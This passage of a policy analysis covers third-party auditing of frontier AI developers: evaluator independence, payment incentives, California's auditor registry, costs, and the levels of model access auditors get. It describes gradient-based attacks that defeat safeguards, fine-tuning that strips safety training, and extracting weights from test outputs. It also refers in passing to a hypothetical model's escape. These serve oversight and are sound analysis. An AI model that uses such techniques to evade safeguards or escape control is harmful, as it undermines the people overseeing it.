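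- whether she disagreed with any key claim, especially about the overall level of each risk.

This is a much broader task than the Illinois audit, because the evaluator could write that Alder's pathogen quiz was useless.

The rule on publication is also unusually favourable to the evaluator. Alder generally could not restrict what she published, and she could complain publicly about how it had treated her during the review. She could not, however, copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as trade secrets, national-security matters or a model's architecture, cost and size. Alder could still try to label an embarrassing fact confidential, so a statute would have to let someone else settle such disputes.

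An evaluator would count as independent if it had no financial interest in the developer and the people involved in the review had no major conflicts of interest. To qualify, evaluators would certify their independence, perhaps by disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. Anthropic also suggests waiting periods before an evaluator can take a job with a developer. The basic definition leaves much open to interpretation. A firm that owned no shares in Alder but got most of its income from Alder's fees might pass, even though it would have a strong financial reason to keep Alder as a client.

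Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also proposes that the government publish standards for evaluators and consider licensing them. Ideally, in its view, a government agency would become able to conduct the evaluations entirely by itself, and could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators.

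The choice of evaluator would matter more under this plan than in Illinois because an agency might be able to block models. In one version Anthropic offers, the agency could do so only if the developer had skipped required work, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, or if either one's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger. This would protect companies from officials with a grudge, but it would also leave the agency unable to stop a dangerous model that the developer and a qualified evaluator had both misjudged.

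Anthropic's confidential draft bill later showed how the plan might become law. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The company says the draft represents the June proposals, but registration alone is a weaker safeguard than ratings and random assignment. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

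### What the British and American institutes do now

Britain's AI Security Institute began work in 2023 and soon built what it called one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. It tests models, some before release, and publishes research on testing methods. It works by agreement with developers and does not license models, so a bad result can embarrass a company or lead it to make changes, but the institute cannot block a release.

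The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and has also relied on voluntary agreements for its testing. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act draft would have established CAISI in law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Under that draft, CAISI would license the private auditors and spend much of its effort overseeing them.

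Staffing may be less of an obstacle than it first appears. Suppose four developers each release seven models a year, and testing a model for one kind of risk takes ten specialists four weeks. Testing all 28 models would take a team of ten 112 weeks, which is a year's work for about 25 specialists. Covering four kinds of risk would take about 100 specialists. A budget of $100 million could cover their salaries several times over, although part of it would go to computing and the specialists could earn more at a developer. The estimate would be far too low if the institute also had to monitor models throughout training.

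Politics is a harder problem when the government runs the audit. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals, or wants to use a model itself, may not welcome a bad result. It could also be harsher on a company it dislikes. To guard against this, Anthropic's framework proposes that no developer gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities and test record, and that developers have a quick route to court. Voluntary testing has the opposite weakness, because the company can stop cooperating when the institute becomes troublesome.

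### Evaluators stationed inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies committed to hosting outside evaluators, whom GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes as having employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The main reason for wanting them is timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is not neutral, because it sells evaluations and wants this role, but Alder's escape on March 3 illustrates why it is right about timing.

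GovAI recommends starting with three subjects: how the company monitors AI agents working inside it, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. It wants continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. Stationing evaluators at the company can also improve security, since they can examine sensitive material under the company's controls without taking it off site.

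An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), adds conditions about who the evaluators are. Under these conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisations or have other significant business with them, and no reward may depend on the findings. Each company should also host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This would be useful protection, because a single evaluator may come to share the company's assumptions without noticing. However, the forum's members have a stake in the idea, and Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that they have extensive financial and staffing ties to the AI industry.

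Voluntary arrangements can fall short of what companies promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16 the company signed agreements with the four outside organisations in its pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

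Bak-Coleman notes that the idea borrows from nuclear safety. But resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which assigns them to plants and limits how long they stay at each one. OpenAI chose its own four assessors and signed contracts with them.

The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would come closer to the nuclear model by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. When its sponsors released an outline on November 19, Celeste Maloy, the Republican among them, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

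In October, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California Governor Newsom had asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the most powerful developers. On December 7, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would make them compulsory. According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), the state would assign evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, the stage at which Alder's model escaped.

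The spending test would close one of the gaps in the Illinois thresholds. Birch, the imaginary developer with a very large model and only $60 million in revenue, needs no auditor in Illinois, but it would have to host an evaluator in California if investors were funding more than $100 million of its frontier research a year. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, assuming that legislators will fix its technical faults. He reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and the state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor, which gives it more official backing than most audit bills have at the start. *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026) points out that the bill could conflict with federal law if Congress adopted the Great American AI Act as drafted.

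If the state assigned evaluators, developers could not choose lenient ones, but an evaluator could still become lenient after a year of working closely with a developer's staff. In banking, for example, Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed in 2012, later released recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman, even though they worked for a public body and did not depend on the bank for their pay. A legislature that wants evaluators inside AI companies should therefore rotate them, as the nuclear regulator does, and let each one report serious concerns directly to the state without first getting her team's agreement.

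## Paying auditors, keeping them independent and finding enough of them

Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its auditor and decide each year whether to rehire her. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, but the auditor still knows that the developer can replace her the next year if it dislikes an honest report. Most audit markets work this way. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

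### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, pays its auditor $1 million a year. The work costs her firm $700,000, leaving a profit of $300,000. She expects to do five more audits, which would earn the firm another $1.5 million in profit. She then discovers that Alder skipped a required safety test. If reporting this raises the chance of losing Alder as a client by 60 percentage points, it costs the firm an average of $900,000 in future profit.

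Leaving the skipped test out of the report is risky too. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone finds out, and that the firm would then lose $5 million in fines and other business. The average cost is $250,000, so the false report leaves the firm $650,000 better off. In general, a false report pays if

*r* × *F* > *q* × *L*

where *F* is the future profit from the client, *r* is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing it, *q* is the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose. For Alder's auditor, honesty pays only if the chance of discovery is above 18 per cent or the loss is above $18 million.

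Consulting makes the temptation much greater. If Alder also buys advice that earns the firm $1 million a year in profit, being honest costs the firm $3.9 million on average, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 78 per cent to make dishonesty unprofitable.

In frontier safety, a careless auditor is likely to face little chance of being caught and small consequences if she is. A company that reports cash it doesn't have eventually runs out of money, but a skipped safety test may never lead to visible harm. The Illinois Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor, so her main risk is to her reputation.

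Most leniency probably involves no deliberate lie. An auditor can accept a weak explanation, or decide that a breach was not "material", and still believe she is being fair. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Punishing fraud does little to prevent this bias, which is a good reason to change who chooses and pays the auditor.

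### Enron's auditor

A valuable reputation may not protect a large firm from this temptation. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, only about 0.6 per cent of its worldwide revenue. About $27 million of that was for consulting and other non-audit work. After Enron collapsed in 2001, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

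Enron's fees were not nearly worth the risk to Andersen's reputation. But the partners in Houston had different incentives from the firm as a whole, because their careers depended heavily on Enron and colleagues around the world would share the damage from a scandal. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work. Similarly, a big accounting firm could easily do without Alder's fee, but the partner in charge of Alder's audit might miss her next promotion if the firm lost the client. An audit law should therefore also stop firms from tying a partner's pay to keeping the client.

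Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors of public companies from selling most kinds of consulting to the same client, required lead partners to rotate after five years, and put a committee of directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created a board that inspects auditors and can fine them. The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it.

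These reforms did not make audits reliable. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support her opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But licensed professionals carried out these audits to detailed standards, and AI auditors will start without licences or detailed standards.

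### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Evidently, many auditors were skipping some of the readings.

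Gujarat's old rules already included several remedies that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so auditors who made up readings faced little risk of punishment.

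Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment in 2009 and 2010. It included all 473 plants they found eligible in two industrial regions. They chose 233 plants at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit;
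- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, which allowed the researchers to compare the two groups.

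| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of particle readings were above the limit, but the rechecks showed that 59 per cent were. The new rules made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the new incentives changed auditors' behaviour rather than simply attracting more honest firms.

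The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

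The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody rechecked their work, and those known for leniency would still win business without random assignment. An assigned auditor would also have reason to skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

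Gujarat adopted a version of the reform in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random across the state and that plants pay a fixed fee. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The Gujarat results probably apply best to bias audits of hiring tools. Many employers need such audits, many firms could do them, and a second auditor can recalculate the selection rates from the same data. The comparison is weaker for audits of frontier developers.

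The colleges could check an auditor's reading by sampling the same chimney ten days later, but no instrument measures catastrophic risk. A second auditor could check whether Alder ran a test on the date it claimed. But if auditors were paid a bonus for agreeing on whether Alder's safeguards were adequate, both would have an incentive to give the conventional answer. A law should therefore reward accuracy only on facts that someone can verify, such as whether the test records are complete.

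The market would also be much smaller. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the plants. Only about ten developers might need an auditor under the Illinois Act, and perhaps only about as many auditors could do the work. Choosing at random from even three qualified firms would stop Alder from picking the most lenient one, but all three might still try to please Alder if they hoped to sell it something else. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, which seems sensible for a frontier developer.

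More truthful reports may also change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'. The dirtiest plants cut pollution because the regulator was likely to punish them, but in Illinois an unfavourable report has no automatic effect. The experiment is good evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the audited company does not choose and pay them, but we can learn little from it about how much safer the models would become.

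### Comparing the remedies

Without any remedy, Alder's auditor costs her firm $900,000 on average if she reports honestly and $250,000 if she reports falsely.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment and a fixed fee from a common pool | Alder cannot replace her, so the $900,000 falls to almost nothing | Few auditors to assign; someone has to set the fee |
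| Rechecking one audit in five | Chance of discovery rises from 5 to 24 per cent, so a false report costs $1.2 million | Needs a second competent team |
| Three-year limit on auditing the same company | Honesty costs $360,000 in the first year, $180,000 in the second and nothing in the third | Each new auditor has to learn the business; leniency still attracts other clients |
| Ban on consulting for the client | Removes up to $3 million of extra temptation | Leaves the audit fee itself |
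| Licensing | Raises the loss from a false report, because she could lose all her audit work | Useless if nobody detects false reports |
| Penalties for auditors | A penalty large enough to raise her total loss above $18 million makes honesty pay | A small firm cannot pay it, and a good firm may refuse the work |

The figure for rechecking assumes that the second team always notices a false report. Rotation and licensing probably work only if somebody regularly rechecks the auditors' work. Gujarat had forms of both when auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

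Paying auditors in advance is a cheaper partial remedy. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2008 agreement in which New York's Attorney General got credit rating agencies to require upfront payment for ratings. If Alder paid its auditor this way, it could not withhold the fee after seeing a draft, but it could still choose a different auditor the next year.

Random assignment and pooled funding deal most directly with the conflict of interest, but their success depends on the body that runs them. In England, a central body, rather than the councils themselves, appoints most councils' auditors and sets the fees. An official review warned in 2020 that these fees were at least a quarter too low. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had completed only five of 467 audits for the previous financial year. An AI agency that kept fees low to please developers could cause a similar shortfall in audits.

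A workable law for frontier developers could combine several of these remedies. A state agency would keep a list of qualified auditors and randomly assign one to each developer for three years. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, much as the largest online platforms pay for the European Commission's supervision of them. A second team would repeat the factual parts of one audit in five. Developers should be able to reject an auditor with a proven conflict of interest, and perhaps one other without giving a reason, since they have to trust the auditor with their secrets. In its framework, Anthropic, one of the developers such a law would cover, already suggests random assignment in high-stakes cases.

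### What California's registry requires

California regulates AI auditors through registration and rules of conduct, but does not regulate how they are chosen or paid. AB 1405, the companion to SB 813, requires the Government Operations Agency to create an online registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text of the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

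A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Earlier drafts were narrower. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a version that covered only audits required by state statute, and notes that no statute required one at the time. Under the final wording, a developer that voluntarily hires someone to check its compliance with SB 53 would apparently need a registered auditor. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help with a weapon may fall outside the definition, because it does not assess the company's controls.

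To register, an auditor must list her certifications, describe her services, name the standards she applies and explain any claims about how accurate her methods are. She does not have to pass an exam. The agency must publish this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Each audit team must collectively have the necessary skills and follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. The audit report must describe what the auditor could not examine, including any gaps in her access, and she must keep her evidence for at least ten years.

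The main independence rules are that:

- an auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity, though a reasonable audit fee does not count by itself;
- she may not audit a system or process that she materially designed, built or operated for the client;
- nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit;
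- nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. The 2025 version banned an auditor from working for the client for 12 months after the audit, whereas the final law allows her to start negotiating for a job there within days of signing the report. Legislators also removed the explicit ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, although the duty to exercise impartial judgement prohibits much of the same conduct. The agency can adopt further professional standards, so it could restore the waiting period without new legislation.

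Licensed accountants must register too, but they satisfy the law's rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the state accountancy board, which investigates. Relying on the profession's standards avoids making accountants follow two sets of rules, but specialist AI firms will work under newer and less detailed rules.

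AB 1405 should make false reports somewhat easier to discover. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and audit firms may not punish employees who do. TechNet and other trade groups objected that existing law already protected whistleblowers and that a second set of rules could confuse them. But an auditor's junior staff are most likely to know that nobody read a test log, so a clear way to report it is worth some duplication. The law sets no fines of its own, but the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer her to the Attorney General after giving her a chance to fix or contest the problem.

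In its August 2025 letter on AB 1018, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected that the bill would make companies bear the cost of an auditor's mistakes while the auditor faced no liability. The complaint is fair, and the threat of removal from the registry partly answers it by giving auditors something to lose. But a company that paid for a negligent audit still gets no compensation under AB 1405. Making auditors liable for negligence would address the complaint more directly than the self-assessment the coalition preferred.

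The Business Software Alliance opposed both AB 1405 and SB 813, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CIO Dive that the laws would make businesses more aware of the auditors available to them. Under AB 1405, though, Alder would still choose and pay its auditor, and an honest report would still put $900,000 of the audit firm's future profit at risk, the largest amount in the example.

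### Are there enough auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition suggested that perhaps only one company could provide the audits that AB 1018 required, and predicted that a mandate would let the few existing auditors charge inflated fees. The claim that only one company could do the work is hard to believe for systems that affect decisions about people. In *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already named three auditors, Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl, and attributed the industry's growth largely to New York City's law on hiring tools.

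The British government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the United Kingdom and employed about 12,600 people. Only 84 of the firms specialised in it. The rest included consultancies and technology companies that sold assurance alongside other products. "Assurance" here includes both software that monitors data quality and advice on writing policies, so most of these firms have never done anything like a frontier audit.

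To audit Alder, a firm would need staff who understand dangerous-capability tests, experience in weighing evidence, and enough security to handle unreleased models. It also could not have significant business with Alder. Nobody has published a count of British firms that meet all four conditions. A reasonable guess is fewer than 20, and perhaps fewer than five without new staff or partners. The trade groups' claim that there are too few auditors is therefore much more accurate for frontier developers than for hiring tools.

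A frontier mandate would not need many people, however. If ten developers each needed 15 auditors for three months, the work would total 450 person-months, or about 38 people working full-time for a year. The difficulty is finding people with the right skills in firms that are also independent. Illinois makes this easier by letting an auditor contract with technical experts, so an accounting firm could examine Alder's records with help from a specialist laboratory.

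Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse. British accountants generally may not audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10 per cent of their firm's income. Under a similar rule, an auditor charging Alder $1 million a year would need an income of at least $10 million, which could exclude most specialist laboratories. Large accounting firms would meet the test easily but may have other conflicts. PwC, for example, became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, which would make it a poor choice to audit OpenAI. A common fund would help here too, because a small laboratory could rely on audit work without having to please any one developer.

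Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported AB 1405, and Fortune both expected people to move into auditing once a market for it existed. This is likely for bias audits, which a competent statistician could learn to do fairly quickly. It will take longer for audits of biological weapons risks, which require rare expertise and for which the laboratories compete for the same people. A drafter could apply the requirement to the few largest developers first and add others as the number of auditors grows.

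### What an audit costs

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimated in 2023 that an audit can cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", but gave no source. The figure is plausible for a serious examination of one company, but could be too low for a frontier developer. Fifteen auditors working for three months at $25,000 a month each, including overheads, would cost about $1.1 million. The company's staff would also need time to find records and answer questions.

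Who pays for an audit matters most. The table uses $300,000 as a typical value for the Chamber's estimate and adds a much more expensive audit for comparison.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost to the company | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer at the Illinois threshold | $500 million | $300,000 | 0.06% |
| The same developer, with a very thorough audit | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
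| Small employer that uses a hiring tool | $2 million | $300,000 | 15% |
| The same employer, sharing the cost of one audit of the tool with 499 others | $2 million | $600 | 0.03% |

A developer at the threshold could afford even the $5 million audit, though the expense would be noticeable. At a 10 per cent profit margin, a $300,000 audit would cost the small employer more than a year's profit. The employer would probably stop using the tool. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that small companies might merge or stay out of the market. It also expected developers to pass audit costs on to customers, but this is much less worrying when one audit serves hundreds of customers.

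The July 2025 version of AB 1018 moved towards this arrangement. It removed deployers' explicit audit duty, but in some circumstances it still gave developers' duties to a deployer whose system affected more than 6,000 people in three years. For a business just above that limit, a $300,000 annual audit would cost about $150 per person affected, which is a lot for screening a job application but more reasonable for deciding on a mortgage.

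An audit shared by 500 employers cannot show how each one uses the scores. A small employer could instead send its selection figures to the seller each year, and the seller's auditor could investigate employers with unusual results. This would cost far less than 500 separate audits, but it would work only if employers reported honestly and the auditor could check some of the figures against the original applications.

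## Setting the access that auditors and outside researchers get

Even an auditor whom the developer cannot choose or dismiss can examine only what the developer lets her see. Independent academics and journalists are in a weaker position, because a company can close their accounts for testing its model too hard. An audit law has to specify what auditors may examine, and it can also protect people who test models without an invitation.

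### What each level of access reveals

How much an audit can find depends heavily on access, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Besides black-box and white-box access, they discuss grey-box access, a term from software testing for a limited view of a system's internal signals. They also introduce "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built and uses the model.

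| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could establish about Alder | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Answers to her own prompts | The model gives dangerous help when she words a request in a certain way | Whether other wordings would work |
| Grey-box | Answers plus signals such as the probability of each word | How close the model came to giving a dangerous answer | Knowledge that safety training has suppressed |
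| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Whether the model still has that knowledge | What staff knew and did |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Whether Alder left a bad result out of its report | How the model behaves in cases that nobody at Alder tested |

If an auditor with black-box access asks Alder's model about a pathogen and gets a refusal, she cannot tell whether the model produced the refusal or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

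Access to a model's probabilities can greatly reduce the testing an auditor has to do. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose Alder's model has a 1 in 50,000 chance of starting to comply with a dangerous request, and then a 1 in 2 chance of giving a particular set of instructions. The chance that it does both is 1 in 100,000. An auditor who saw only outputs would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to rule out a higher failure rate, but one who saw the probabilities could calculate the figure from a single pass through the text. The model could word the same instructions in many other ways, so her figure would be a minimum, and it would apply only to that request.

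White-box access allows much stronger attacks. An auditor who has the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for text that defeats a safeguard. This text often looks like gibberish that no human tester would try. Black-box testers can borrow this method to some extent by developing attacks on an open model and then trying them on a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who did this.

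An auditor with white-box access can also retrain the model. Casper and colleagues cite research that found that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures. If such brief retraining led Alder's model to explain how to make a pathogen, the model probably had most of the knowledge already.

Reading a model's internal activity can provide evidence that something is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only collect answers and look for flattery. With white-box access, she could train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a user had said he was conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, the model would probably not be adapting its answers to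 that fact. This evidence is stronger but not conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed.

None of these methods would reveal that Alder's staff ran a harder test in February and left it out of their report. The auditor needs records and interviews to find that out. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give auditors access to the model, staff, governance records, and information about how a company allocates its computing power. Computing records could reveal a large training run that Alder had never mentioned.

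In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found that voluntary outside audits of leading models had, as far as the public knew, involved only black-box access and limited documents. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products. Developers who shared more usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. Access has since become more varied. METR had only remote access and some company information for its work on Claude Mythos 5.2, while OpenAI's November pilot is meant to bring assessors inside the company.

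### Protecting weights and trade secrets

Developers worry that deep access gives thieves and competitors more opportunities to obtain sensitive material. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should get only the information they need, and should show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. It also wants developers to protect their training data and model weights.

Weights are hard to smuggle out, however, because there are so many of them. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. If Alder let an auditor run any test on its servers but allowed only 10 megabytes of results to leave each day, copying the model would take about 274 years.

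Casper and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "de facto white-box access", meaning that the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison, it permits every testing technique that full white-box access does. The risk of theft is therefore a poor reason to refuse white-box tests, because the company can guard against it by keeping the weights on its own servers.

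Test results can themselves leak parts of a model. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*. If an auditor sees both the inputs and the products, she can work out the weights. With enough independent inputs arranged as the columns of a square table *X*, and the products as the columns of *Y*,

*Y* = *WX*, so *W* = *YX*⁻¹

Stealing a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs would require no more than 10,000 readings. These would fill 200 megabytes, so the daily limit would stretch the theft to 20 days. The risk of such theft is real. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that steal parts of a production language model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone rule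 on the objections, which would be much better than banning whole categories of test.

An auditor can take a trade secret more easily than a terabyte of model weights, because a valuable training trick may fit in one sentence that she can remember even if Alder forbids her to take notes. Protecting such secrets depends on confidentiality contracts and penalties, as it does in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. This is plausible, but in a small market one auditor may also learn the secrets of several competitors. A law could require separate teams for competing clients and a waiting period before an auditor joins any developer.

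The auditor can use a secure room at the developer's offices for work that remote tools do not support. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, so on-site inspection can be used even where information is very sensitive. But strict limits on what auditors may copy or keep can make an audit impossible to check later. Illinois lets a developer stop its auditor from copying or keeping materials, while California's registry law requires auditors to keep their evidence for at least ten years. A sealed archive on the developer's premises, which neither side could change alone, would protect the developer's information and preserve the evidence for later checks.

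Some companies have also argued that auditors do not need deep access. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU legislators in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Source code alone does reveal little about how a trained model will behave, but that does not make black-box tests sufficient, and it is a reason to give auditors the weights and training records as well.

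### User privacy and legal privilege

An auditor checking whether Alder's safeguards work in practice may need to read what customers wrote, including medical questions and business plans. But often she needs only counts. Alder could run her queries on its own servers and return, for example, the number of conversations that its pathogen filter flagged and the number that staff reviewed.

Even a simple count can reveal information about one person. If an auditor asks how many people in a town triggered the filter and gets 412, then repeats the query without one named resident and gets 411, she knows that he triggered it. The system can guard against this by adding a small random error to each answer, which is the idea behind differential privacy.

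Another option is to let auditors write their tests using a mock model and invented data. The developer then runs the finished tests on the real model and data. In *Comments from Researchers at Boston University and University of Chicago*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2023) also point to zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about software without revealing the software. Alder could in principle prove that a particular model answered 36 of the quiz's 40 questions correctly while keeping the weights secret. The proof would take far more computing than the quiz and would not show whether the quiz was any good.

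Tools that limit an auditor to agreed questions suit one who already knows what to ask. With only those tools, she would probably have missed the model's escape on March 3, which she might have found only by browsing the logs and noticing something odd. To do that, she needs access to the original records in a place the developer controls, with customers' names removed where possible.

Canetti and colleagues argue that companies have often used privacy and intellectual property as pretexts to avoid scrutiny. They want any company that claims scrutiny would conflict with either one to substantiate the claim and show that there is no workable solution. Several of them develop privacy technologies and may be optimistic about what those technologies can do, but the rule is sensible because the company knows its own systems best.

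Legal privilege is harder to reconcile with an audit. If Alder's lawyers investigated the escape and wrote a candid memo about who was at fault, showing it to an outside auditor would generally waive attorney-client privilege in American courts, and people suing Alder could demand the memo. Material that lawyers prepare for litigation has stronger protection. In a 2010 case involving the accounting firm Deloitte, a federal appeals court held that showing such material to an auditor did not by itself end the protection.

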